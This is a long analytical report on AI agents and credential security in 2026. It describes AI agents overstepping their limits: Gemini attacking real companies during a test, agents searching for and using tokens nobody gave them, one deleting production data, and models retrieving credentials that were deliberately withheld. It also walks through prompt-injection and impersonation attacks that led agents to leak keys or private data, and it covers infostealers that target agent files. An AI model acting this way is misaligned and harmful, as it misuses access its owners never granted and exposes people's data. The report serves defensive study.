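Google learned of the intrusions from Irregular in late July and confirmed them publicly in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes a statement by Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, that the model thought the websites were part of the test and that it stopped in all three cases. Google does not regard the incidents as misalignment, because the model stopped once it worked out where it was. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns,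 2026) blames human error, because Gemini could not have reached the companies if Irregular had configured the test properly.

If the explanations from Google and the PocketOS agent are right, Gemini mistook real companies for part of a test, and the PocketOS agent mistook production data for staging data. The credentials did not prevent either mistake, because a valid credential works whether or not the agent using it understands what it gives access to.

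### Old carelessness or a new risk

A commentary in SC Media, a security news outlet, argues that the Gemini incidents are an old problem. In two of the three cases, it says, Gemini only did what anyone with the credential could have done, and the real failure was to leave a working credential in a public repository and never cancel it. It cites figures from GitGuardian, which counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of the secrets GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. The commentary accepts that AI changes how quickly someone can find and use such a credential, but says it doesn't change the underlying weakness.

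This argument is persuasive for Gemini, whose task was to break into a company. Looking for credentials was a sensible way to do what Irregular had asked, and a human attacker could have found the same keys. The argument is less persuasive for PocketOS, where the token was on a private machine. The usual worry there would be a thief or malware, but this agent had legitimate access and an ordinary task, and it started looking for a token without anyone suggesting it. A forgotten key in a private file is riskier when an agent with access to those files may search for keys whenever it meets an obstacle.

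Anthropic had seen this behaviour before PocketOS did. In February, it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. The card lists "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" among the behaviours that staff observed while using the model internally. In one case, an employee asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found a GitHub token that it had identified as someone else's, and used it without asking the employee to log in.

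In another case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer it was using, and used it to post a question to a Slack bot in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic notes that the user had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, so this case is less clear-cut than the one on GitHub. But the PocketOS agent used the same method two months later, sending a web request from the command line with a token it had found itself.

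Anthropic also had another model monitor about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work. The monitoring found occasional further cases in which Opus 4.6 acquired tokens, and others in which it used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. Anthropic does not give a rate for either. It found that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to take directly destructive actions, so the deletion at PocketOS may be less typical of the model than the preceding search for a token.

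Later models have done similar things. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, on 7 April. A passage quoted by a Hacker News user describes early versions of the model searching for credentials through a part of the operating system that exposes information about running programs. In several cases, they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and source code. This is stronger evidence than the Opus 4.6 cases that deleting stray key files is not enough, because the model also looked inside running programs. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, a broader category that need not involve credentials.

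These cards all come from one developer, but Lim and Neo's tests show that other developers' models behave the same way. Anthropic found that changing Opus 4.6's instructions reduced some of its excess initiative in coding work, and it updated its coding tool, Claude Code, to do this. PocketOS was running the model through Cursor, which has its own system prompt, so a change to Claude Code would not have protected it.

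## METR: an agent tells a stranger its key

The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it, but the token stayed inside the company. In March 2026, an agent at METR, a research non-profit that tests how well advanced AI models carry out long tasks, gave its API key to an outsider who asked for it. The outsider used the key for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits.

### The theft

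METR (2026) published its own account of the theft on 31 August. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal virtual machine hosted by Amazon and controlling them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard on the public internet, behind a Google login. But AI had written much of the dashboard's code, and the login had a fail-open flaw: when the check broke, it let everyone in. The dashboard gave no warning and stayed open for several days.

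METR suspects that the attacker was searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents, hoping to find keys. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key for the company that provided its models, and the agent gave it. The attacker also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the machine remotely. METR does not explain how the attacker added it, but someone who can add an SSH key can usually run commands too. The attacker could probably have found the API key without the agent's help, so a refusal might only have slowed the attacker down.

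METR lost no money, because the models' developer had given it the credits for free. The credits were still worth stealing, since criminals resell AI access, sometimes for 70% to 90% less than the standard price according to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*.

METR discovered the theft when it realised that a large increase in model usage was not part of any evaluation. The discovery took so long partly because METR's evaluations normally use a lot of computing, and its staff were used to seeing spurious errors about usage limits. There was also no bill to alert them. A spending limit would have stopped the thief even if nobody had noticed the theft, but at the time METR could not set one on this kind of key.

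The damage was limited mainly because the key worked only for models that were already public. METR keeps its keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards behind internal barriers, and this researcher had no access to those keys. After finding the source, METR stopped the machine, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. Calif, a security firm working for METR, confirmed its findings, and METR found no compromise beyond the one key. It has since tightened its rules about putting METR credentials on machines it does not manage.

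### The failed campaign in May

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to the newest models. The attackers used agents to search for weaknesses in its public systems. They also tried stolen passwords, requested OAuth tokens and sent staff deceptive messages. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) reports that nobody has attributed the March or May attacks to a known group.

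The campaign failed partly because METR reacted quickly. It turned off nearly all its public services, and its own staff's access to sensitive data, while it worked out the scope of the attack. METR was also lucky. Its public website for viewing evaluation transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data, and the database behind the site contained some sensitive material by mistake. The attackers briefly tried the site but, as far as METR can tell, did not find the bug. METR took the site down with the other services and restored it a few days later, still unaware of the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually reported.

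### Why an agent can disclose a key

An ordinary program attaches its key to certain requests and has no function for discussing it, but an agent can put any text it has, including a key, into a reply, a file or a web form. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that a conventional application confines a secret to a few trusted processes, whereas a secret in a model's context, the text the model is working from, can be copied to many other places.

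A key may be in the context because a user pasted it into the chat or the agent's software loaded a settings file that contained it. Otherwise, the agent may be able to get it by opening a file or listing the environment variables. Keys also enter the context by accident through debugging output, which accounted for 73.5% of the flaws in the skills that Chen and colleagues examined. A model provider's key does not need to be in the context, because the software that calls the model uses it.

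If an agent can reveal its key, the model has to judge whether the person asking should have it. At METR, the attacker was using the researcher's dashboard. With the login broken, the model probably had only the wording of the message to distinguish the attacker from the researcher.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing this kind of judgement in agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to files, messaging accounts and a command line. On the chat service Discord, a researcher took the display name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed that the account number was different and refused to cooperate. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange, it accepted the name and deleted its own memory and settings files on request. Another agent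 refused to give an outsider its owner's Social Security number, then revealed it when the same person asked for the whole email that contained it.

Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, but agents on Claude Opus 4.6 also carried out file commands for people who were not their owners. The agents resisted other attempts, including more than a dozen with fake administrator commands. These are case studies, so they do not measure how often such attacks succeed. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the agent its owner's permanent Discord account number, which would help on Discord but not on services without a stable identifier.

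When instructions arrive in a web page or an email, the agent's software can at least label them as outside content. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. In the models' internal representations, text written like a user's request registered mostly as the user's, even when it was labeled as a tool's output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

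In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", like Hardy's compiler but with a flaw that nobody can fully fix. He recommends limiting what the system can do instead of relying on the model to recognise bad instructions.

### Okta's web form

An agent can also disclose credentials when nobody asks for them. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, describe tests that Okta ran on OpenClaw agents and published on 28 April. In one, they set up a website for a fictitious pie business and told an agent to fill in its form, which asked for an email address and other routine details. The agent's system prompt mentioned a tool for managing credentials but contained no instruction to reveal any. The agent entered its entire credential store, including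 passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens, in the email field.

The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small "uncensored" model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions. The missing restrictions may not fully explain the result, because a more capable model would also be less likely to answer a question about an email address with passwords. Kirk and Daly do not say how many times they ran the test or whether they tried the same form with other models.

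Their other tests included agents on two Anthropic models, and both disclosed credentials. An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a Wi-Fi password from a Mac's password store and sent it to an attacker through the messaging app Telegram. The user had earlier permanently approved access to that entry. For the test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kirk and Daly assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. They obtained an OAuth token by dividing the disclosure into steps that each looked less risky, and by restarting the agent partway through so that it lost track of what it had done. Agents on Claude models often recognised suspicious requests, and one refused to write code that would have exposed the credentials in its context. In *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk told IT Brew that tricking an agent takes "long and slow" work.

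Okta has a commercial interest in these results, but researchers elsewhere have found the same weakness in more capable systems. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub disclosed keys after reading text an outsider had posted. *CredLeakBench* (2026) found that credential leakage was a consistent failure across seven models, including when the user had never asked the agent to log in anywhere. Perhaps only weak models disclose keys spontaneously, as in the pie test, but more capable models also disclose them when deceived.

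*CredLeakBench* also found that explicitly checking where the information was going could reduce leaks and help agents finish legitimate tasks. Stricter policies also reduced leaks, but partly by making agents less likely to act at all. Checking the destination would help with a fraudulent website, but it might not have helped at METR, where the key went to the dashboard the researcher normally used.

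### Private data leaves and the token stays

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed that an attacker could get private data through an agent's credential without obtaining the credential. In its example, a user has connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to GitHub's official MCP server. The user has one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository, and the attacker posts one containing instructions for the agent.

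The attack began when the user asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, read the attacker's issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The user was fictional, and the repositories were made for the demonstration.

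GitHub received only valid requests, made with the user's own access. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users approve them all in advance. Invariant Labs attributes the problem to the design of the whole agent system and says GitHub could not fix it in the server alone. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* explains that the server combined access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out. An agent with all three is open to this attack even if every tool works as intended.

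GitHub has since added several protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote MCP server would block tool calls containing exposed secrets in public repositories. In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter that removes hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, and an optional lockdown mode for public repositories that shows the agent only content from people with permission to change the code. The table compares these measures with two others.

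| Measure | Effect on disclosure of a key | Effect on the 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block secrets in tool calls | Stops keys that the scanner recognises | None, because a salary or project name is not a secret key |
| Remove hidden text | Stops attempts that depend on hidden instructions | None, because the instructions were in readable text |
| Lockdown mode | Stops requests that outsiders post in public repositories | Stops it, because the attacker had no permission to change the code |
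| Limit the token to the public repository | The agent can still disclose it, but a thief gains less | Stops it, because the agent cannot read the private repositories |
| Keep the token where the agent cannot read it | Stops it | None |

Lockdown mode is GitHub's most useful addition against this attack, but users have to turn it on, and it had a flaw. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026), when several people shared one server in a certain mode, the server ran every later user's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

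### What hiding the key leaves open

GitHub went further with Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent runs in an isolated container, while separate programs hold the credentials for the model and for GitHub's MCP server. GitHub acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence can still do harm without any secrets, so it also checks the agent's changes before they take effect.

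*GitLost*, published by the security company Noma in July 2026, shows that private data could still get out. Levi tested a workflow that could read an organisation's other repositories and post public comments. An outsider's issue led the agent to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. Levi does not discuss whether the agent could see its credentials, but the attack did not require this. The result applies to that configuration, since an agent without access to private repositories would have had no private file to copy.

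Hiding a key therefore prevents disclosure but not misuse in place. If a key is disclosed, the owner has to cancel it. Replacing the key does not prevent further misuse in place if the agent keeps the same permissions and reads the same untrusted text, so the owner has to change what the agent may do or whose instructions can reach it.

If METR had used a broker, a program that holds keys for agents and adds them to their requests, the attacker could not have stolen the key. But while the dashboard was open, the attacker could still have told METR's agents to send requests to the models for them. With the SSH key, the attacker might have been able to continue after the dashboard closed. All the requests would have come from the researcher's machine, so METR could have stopped them by switching it off.

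## OpenClaw: malware copies an agent's files

METR's attacker had to find an exposed dashboard and ask an agent for its key. An infostealer can get the same kind of key without contacting the agent, by copying the files where the agent's software stores its credentials, so the model's judgement about whom to trust makes no difference. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported an infection in which malware had copied the settings, keys and notes of an agent built on OpenClaw, the open-source program tested by Okta and by Shapira and colleagues. The malware was an ordinary infostealer, part of a criminal trade older than today's agents.

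### From infection to use

The victim usually starts the infection without knowing it. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes 27 confirmed cases that the security company Elastic investigated on its customers' computers. In 12 of them, a web page imitating a verification check persuaded the victim to copy and run a command. Email attachment filters do not help against this. Other victims download games containing hidden malware, such as the doctored copy of Hearts of Iron IV that Okta traced to one infected machine.

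The people who spread an infostealer often did not write it. Some rent it for as little as a few hundred dollars a month. Boyton and Sancho, in *From Stealers to Systems*, describe a newer arrangement in which the operators supply the malware free and share the proceeds with whoever spreads it. One such group, the CLR Team, offered its recruits 85% of the proceeds. It had more than 150 users, who collected over 30,000 packages of stolen data in six months.

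The malware sends its operator passwords, cookies, tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and certain kinds of files. Criminals call this bundle a log, and one log usually covers one computer. The operator doesn't need to know in advance whether a victim has anything valuable, because the logs are sorted later.

Sellers offer logs on forums, messaging channels and markets with searchable inventories. They have so many that they give some away to attract subscribers. Okta analysed one free batch, released on Telegram on 2 August 2026, which held 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. According to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026), the customers include fraudsters, ransomware gangs' partners and brokers who sell access to company networks.

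A buyer then has to find out which credentials still work. Okta found software that filters logs by service, including a panel that picks out session tokens for AI services. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) claims that criminals now connect AI agents directly to the supply of logs and use them to test sessions on thousands of systems at once, but gives no figure for how common this is.

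The cloud security company Wiz traced how thieves tested and used two stolen keys. The keys came from a compromised hosting platform, not from infostealers. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that someone tried each key with a single query within 30 minutes of obtaining it. One key then received 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, it received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The other key surfaced after seven days in what looked like a resale group and received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. Owners who noticed the first query would have had several days to cancel the keys before the heavy use began.

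In Elastic's 27 cases, attackers moved much faster, logging in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection. That is hardly enough time to sell credentials on a market, so the people running the malware probably used them themselves or passed them on automatically.

### Why multi-factor authentication does not stop a stolen session

Multi-factor authentication adds a second check to the password, such as a code from a phone, but services normally require it only at login. The service then issues a session token, usually a cookie, which the browser sends in place of both checks. A thief who loads that token into another browser can therefore continue the victim's session without entering the password or a code.

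A stronger login method, such as a passkey, does not solve this. A passkey replaces the password with a private key that stays on the user's device, which makes it hard to steal through a fake login page, but the service still issues a session token after login. Boyton and Sancho find that logs containing only passwords are therefore losing value, and that thieves are paying more attention to session tokens.

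A stolen token may not work because it has expired, the user has logged out, or the service accepts requests only from certain network addresses. Okta's free batch contained 561 session tokens for Anthropic's services and 9,829 for Google. On the day of release, 164 of the Anthropic tokens and 9,213 of the Google tokens had not expired. These counts are based only on expiry dates, so some of the unexpired tokens may already have stopped working for other reasons.

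Device-bound session credentials, a newer technique, apply proof of possession to browser sessions. They tie a session to a key on one device so that a copied cookie does not work elsewhere. Chrome has supported them on Windows since version 145, released in March 2026, but each website has to add support too. Google had started encrypting sensitive browser data in 2024, but malware developers quickly found ways around the encryption.

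In August 2026, Anthropic warned some Claude users that thieves had taken over their sessions and were using up their paid allowance. It told them that a computer they used with Claude was probably infected with malware, according to the notice quoted in *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026). The company signed the affected accounts out, cancelled the stolen tokens, deleted saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*. Malwarebytes notes that nobody knows whether the criminals had singled out likely Claude users.

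### The OpenClaw theft

OpenClaw needs credentials to manage a user's email, calendar and messages. Users supply API keys and tokens during setup, and the program stores them in its configuration files, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agents targeted by infostealer malware for the first time*. Hudson Rock found the following files in the data stolen from one victim:

| File | Contents | What it could allow |
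|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json | A gateway token, the user's email address and the location of the agent's working folder | Connecting to the agent from outside, if its port is open to the internet, or sending requests to the AI gateway as the user |
| device.json | The public and private keys of the user's device | Signing messages as that device, and perhaps passing checks meant to admit only trusted devices |
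| soul.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md | The agent's standing instructions and its memory | Learning about the owner's life and how freely the agent may act |

The gateway token is a bearer credential for the agent. A thief who can connect with it may be able to give the agent instructions, which the agent would carry out using its other credentials. The thief could therefore misuse those credentials without stealing them. Hudson Rock considers the private key perhaps the most serious loss. It was stored in an ordinary file, so the malware could copy it.

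The instructions in soul.md told the agent to be "bold with internal actions", such as reading and organising. Hudson Rock infers that the memory files probably contained private messages, calendar entries and daily records of what the user did. It also had its own AI system assess the stolen files, and concluded that an attacker could combine them to take over the victim's whole digital identity. Hudson Rock doesn't report that anyone used the files, and an outsider couldn't use the gateway token to connect if the port was closed.

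The malware collected OpenClaw's files with a general routine that copied files with certain extensions and folders with certain names, because such files often contain secrets. It had no module for OpenClaw, but OpenClaw stores its tokens and keys in files of that kind. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since late 2018.

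Hudson Rock's account is slightly ambiguous about whether the malware targeted OpenClaw. Hudson Rock gives ".openclaw" as an example of the folder names the routine looked for, which suggests that somebody had added the name to a list, but it also writes that the malware captured the agent's data inadvertently. A general sweep and a targeted one may differ by only one entry in that list.

### Stealers that look for agents

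Hudson Rock expected malware developers to start collecting agent data deliberately, and by September 2026 many had. *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* describes the collection rules that Rubín's team at Gen Digital, the maker of Norton antivirus, reconstructed from current infostealers. Amatera takes data from the coding agents Cline and Continue, while Remus takes it from Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. CallbackBeaver added Cursor and Claude to its targets, and Gen Digital saw more than 5,000 samples of it in 30 days. On Macs, Djinn Stealer collects data from at least six AI tools. Rubín also names five less common malware families that collect agent data.

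Over three months, Gen Digital's software detected Amatera and Remus on the computers of tens of thousands of Windows users. Rubín points out that a detection doesn't mean a theft succeeded. Many of those users also may not have had an agent installed. The rules are better evidence of what the criminals want than of how much they have obtained.

The rules have spread quickly because adding a new target takes little work. Many infostealers download their collection rules from the operator, who can specify folders, file names and how deep to search. Once the operator learns where an agent stores its tokens, adding that path to the rules may be enough to make already infected computers send those files too. This does not work for every infostealer, and some agents' data needs extra code to decrypt or interpret.

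Symantec documented the change in one infostealer, Aoki. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026), earlier versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers but ignored AI tools. The newest version that Symantec had found by mid-October also took files or tokens from Claude, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and others. Attackers also collect these files with other malware, which they hide in software packages that developers install.

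Google's threat researchers found more buyers and sellers of AI accounts during 2026, and Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price more than doubled. The prices buyers paid may differ.

### What an agent adds to an infection

An infostealer on a developer's computer would find passwords, cookies and perhaps cloud keys even if the developer had never used an agent. An agent makes the infection worse partly because its MCP configuration may keep keys for a code repository, a database, a ticketing system and a cloud account in one predictable folder. Without the agent, some of those keys might have stayed in a password manager, or never been created because the developer would have used the services through a browser. The thief therefore starts with more credentials and can reach more systems.

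A stolen configuration does not give the thief access to every service it lists. Rubín notes that some connections use short-lived credentials, storage protected by the operating system, or a login that the user has to complete. However, an infostealer running under the user's account may still be able to read protected storage that the agent's software unlocks automatically.

Agents also give users a reason to leave long-lived credentials on the computer, since a token that expires after an hour would interrupt unattended work. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that temporary AWS tokens last one to 12 hours, while tokens saved by AWS's single sign-on system typically last up to 90 days. Google Cloud's refresh tokens generally work until an administrator cancels them. Even a one-hour token would have lasted long enough for the average attacker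 in Elastic's cases.

Permanent keys can remain usable for years after they leak. Truffle Security tested 10,616 AWS key pairs it had found in public code, datasets and other files, and 88% still worked. The median age of the working keys with a known creation date was about five years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*. These keys did not come from infostealers, but their owners also had to notice the leak and replace the key. The type of credential also matters. In a laboratory test by the security company Darktrace, a standard API key gave more access than an OAuth credential did, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*.

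The agent's record of its owner's work is the most unusual part of the theft. Developers use agents to review code, investigate faults and summarise internal documents, and many agents save those conversations. A transcript may contain source code, the names of internal servers, known weaknesses and the people working on a project, as well as keys that the user pasted into the chat. Rubín points out that an attacker might otherwise spend days collecting this information. A thief with an ordinary log of stolen passwords may have hundreds of them and little idea which ones matter, but the transcripts can identify the valuable systems. Even after the victim replaces the stolen keys, the thief still has the rest of the transcript.

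### How much infostealers take

Flashpoint counted 7.4 million infected devices and 1.7 billion stolen credentials in the first half of 2026. Such totals are inexact because each company monitors different criminal sources and counts in its own way. For 2025, Flashpoint's *Navigating 2026’s Converged Threats* (2026) gives 11.1 million infected machines and 3.3 billion stolen credentials and cloud tokens. The threat intelligence company KELA counted 3.9 million machines and about 347 million credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). SpyCloud, which collects stolen data from criminal sources so that companies can respond, counted 642.4 million credentials from 13.2 million infections, according to daily.dev's summary of SpyCloud's findings. The last column of the table shows the number of credentials per machine.

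| Company and period | Infected machines | Credentials | Credentials per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint, 2025 | 11.1 million | 3.3 billion | about 300 |
| KELA, 2025 | 3.9 million | 347 million | about 90 |
| SpyCloud, 2025 | 13.2 million | 642 million | about 50 |
| Flashpoint, first half of 2026 | 7.4 million | 1.7 billion | about 230 |

Flashpoint's credential total for 2025 is more than nine times KELA's. Flashpoint found nearly three times as many infected machines, perhaps because it monitors more sources or because KELA counted only unique machines (KELA's report, quoted in Forbes, 2026). Flashpoint also counted about three times as many credentials per machine, probably because the companies count different things. Flashpoint's total includes cloud tokens, and KELA's 347 million covers only credentials that it attributed to infected machines. KELA (2026) gives a total of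 2.86 billion from all sources, which is much closer to Flashpoint's.

KELA's larger total includes lists of web addresses, usernames and passwords that criminals trade separately from the original logs. Infostealers may have supplied many of these, so 347 million is best read as a minimum. KELA acknowledges that the credentials it counted may or may not have been valid. SpyCloud found more infections than Flashpoint but only about a fifth as many credentials, which suggests that the totals depend heavily on definitions.

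There are fewer figures on the credentials that agents use. SpyCloud's *2026 Identity Exposure Report* (2026) counts 18.1 million API keys and tokens that the company found in criminal sources in 2025, and 6.2 million credentials or login cookies tied to AI tools. Those sources hold data from breaches as well as from infostealers, and the 6.2 million include logins to AI tools that may have no connection to an agent.

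Wiz analysed secrets from infected machines and found that 46% were AWS credentials, 13% Google Cloud credentials, roughly 10% GitHub tokens and about 5% credentials for AI platforms. The 5% figure understates agents' exposure, because a coding agent may well use the AWS and GitHub credentials too. Wiz's data may also include old infections, because one of the three infostealers behind 85.7% of the incidents is RedLine, which police disrupted in October 2024.

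Working AI keys seem to be fairly rare in any one log. In its free batch, Okta found 24 valid API keys for AI services, or about one for every 245 machines, and session tokens for Anthropic's services on about 7% of the machines. Okta concludes that most of the machines had AI-related session tokens, but only by counting general Google logins, which open Gemini along with email and other Google services. Sellers may also keep their best logs for paying customers, and even one working key per 245 machines would add up to tens of thousands across millions of infections.

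### After the action against Lumma

In May 2025, Microsoft and Europol acted against Lumma, then the most widely used infostealer, in an operation that seized about 2,300 web domains. Boyton and Sancho write that Lumma's activity fell briefly, but its operators rebuilt their systems and returned to their usual pace within days. Some customers moved to its rivals Vidar, StealC and Rhadamanthys. Investigators have linked Lumma to the breach at Context.ai, an AI company.

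Recorded Future and Flashpoint report different trends in the volume of stolen credentials, but neither company's figures show a lasting collapse. Recorded Future's *2025 Identity Threat Landscape Report* found 50% more in the second half of 2025 than in the first. Flashpoint's figures suggest a fall over the same period. Security Management's *1.8 Billion Credentials Stolen in the First Half of 2025* gives Flashpoint's count for the first half. Subtracting that from Flashpoint's total for the year leaves about 1.5 billion for the second half, if Flashpoint counted both periods in the same way. Flashpoint's count then rose to 1.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

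Flashpoint's counts of infected devices rose over the same period. Flashpoint describes the 7.4 million in early 2026 as a 27% increase on the previous six months, which implies about 5.8 million in the second half of 2025 and 5.3 million in the first. The counts had fallen by much more before that, from the more than 23 million devices that Flashpoint's *2025 Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives for 2024. Most of that fall came too early for the Lumma action to explain it, and a change in how Flashpoint counts may account for some of it.

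Police had more success against Rhadamanthys in November 2025. Europol reports that the operation, which also targeted two other criminal networks, took down or disrupted more than 1,000 servers. According to Boyton and Sancho, the authorities also suggested that the operator of Rhadamanthys was keeping the most valuable logs instead of passing them to customers. The resulting distrust helped prevent a recovery as quick as Lumma's. Another operation targeted StealC in June 2026, and Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) describes an effort to notify the owners of infected computers so they could change their stolen credentials. The operation came too late in the month to affect Flashpoint's half-year figures much.

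Lumma and its clones were still among the three most common infostealer families in those figures. One clone, Remus, now collects data from Claude, Cursor and OpenCode.

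## Context.ai and Vercel: one stolen login token opens another company

Lumma may also have contributed to a break-in at Vercel, a company that hosts websites. On 19 April 2026, Vercel disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems and read some customers' secrets. The intruder came in through Context.ai, a small AI company. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but one of its employees had signed up for Context.ai's agents with a work Google account. The intruder apparently stole the OAuth token that gave the agents access to that account.

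### From one company to the next

Context.ai released AI Office Suite in June 2025. Consumers could use its agents to make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in users' other applications, according to *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai's statement on the breach.

The chain may have begun in February 2026, when Lumma infected a Context.ai employee's computer. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, informed the one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens too. It also learned that the intruder had apparently used one of the tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, Google's service for company email and documents.

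According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the intruder moved through Vercel's internal systems, listed customers' environment variables and decrypted the readable ones.

| Date in 2026 | Credential | Whose it was | What it opened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Logins and keys for several work services | A Context.ai employee | Perhaps Context.ai's internal systems | Hudson Rock found the infection and inferred its role |
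| March | Unknown | Presumably Context.ai | The AWS environment, including users' OAuth tokens | Context.ai confirms the intrusion, calls the token theft likely and does not explain how the intruder got in |
| March or April | OAuth token held by Context.ai | A Vercel employee | The employee's Google Workspace account | Vercel confirms the takeover, and Context.ai says the intruder appears to have used a token |
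| By 19 April | Google Workspace account | The same employee | The employee's Vercel account, then internal systems | Vercel confirms this |
| By 19 April | Access to internal systems | Vercel | Customers' readable environment variables | Vercel confirms this |

Neither company explains how the intruder got from a token to control of the whole Google account. An OAuth token does not reveal the user's password. This is only a guess, but if this one gave access to email, the intruder could have read login codes or password-reset links, which might also explain how the intruder entered the Vercel account.

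### Was the infection the start?

Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) describes the February infection. The employee's browser history showed searches for Roblox cheats, which often contain Lumma. The malware took credentials for Google Workspace and the developer services Supabase, Datadog and Authkit. Hudson Rock found no other infection at Context.ai in its database, and therefore calls it "highly probable" that the intruder used this one to enter the company.

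This is reasonable circumstantial evidence. The stolen data also contained the identifier of the OAuth application that Vercel later linked to the attack, which suggests the employee worked with that application. But no company sees every infection, as the large differences between Flashpoint's and KELA's counts show. The intruder also may not have used an infostealer. The credentials Hudson Rock names do not include one for AWS, where Context.ai found the intruder.

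One possible explanation is that the employee had access to Context.ai's projects on Vercel, including the page for managing their environment variables. If one of those variables contained an AWS key, the thief could have used it to enter Context.ai's AWS environment. Hudson Rock instead connects the employee's Vercel access directly to the breach at Vercel. But that access covered only the projects Context.ai had as a Vercel customer, whereas Vercel traces the breach to a Vercel employee's Google account.

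Context.ai's statement does not mention malware, and Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) calls the link to the infection unconfirmed. But CyberScoop's headline, *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*, presents it as fact. Trend Micro (2026) first dated the start of the intrusion to around June 2024, but later moved it to about February 2026, when the Lumma infection occurred.

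Hudson Rock had the stolen credentials more than a month before the disclosure, and claims that cancelling them immediately would have prevented the whole attack. The claim is true only if the company's inference is correct, and Hudson Rock sells the kind of monitoring that would have warned of the theft.

### What the employee approved

When a user connects an assistant to a Google account, Google issues OAuth access and refresh tokens. Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (2026) that the product stores these tokens on its own servers so it can send requests to Google. An agent can therefore work in the user's mailbox or files while the user is away.

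The grant can also remain active after the user stops using the product. Someone who tries an assistant for an afternoon may leave a refresh token on its servers that can keep working for months unless somebody cancels it. Neither company has said whether the Vercel employee was still using AI Office Suite. Context.ai shut the product down in March, which stopped its agents but did not by itself cancel any stolen tokens.

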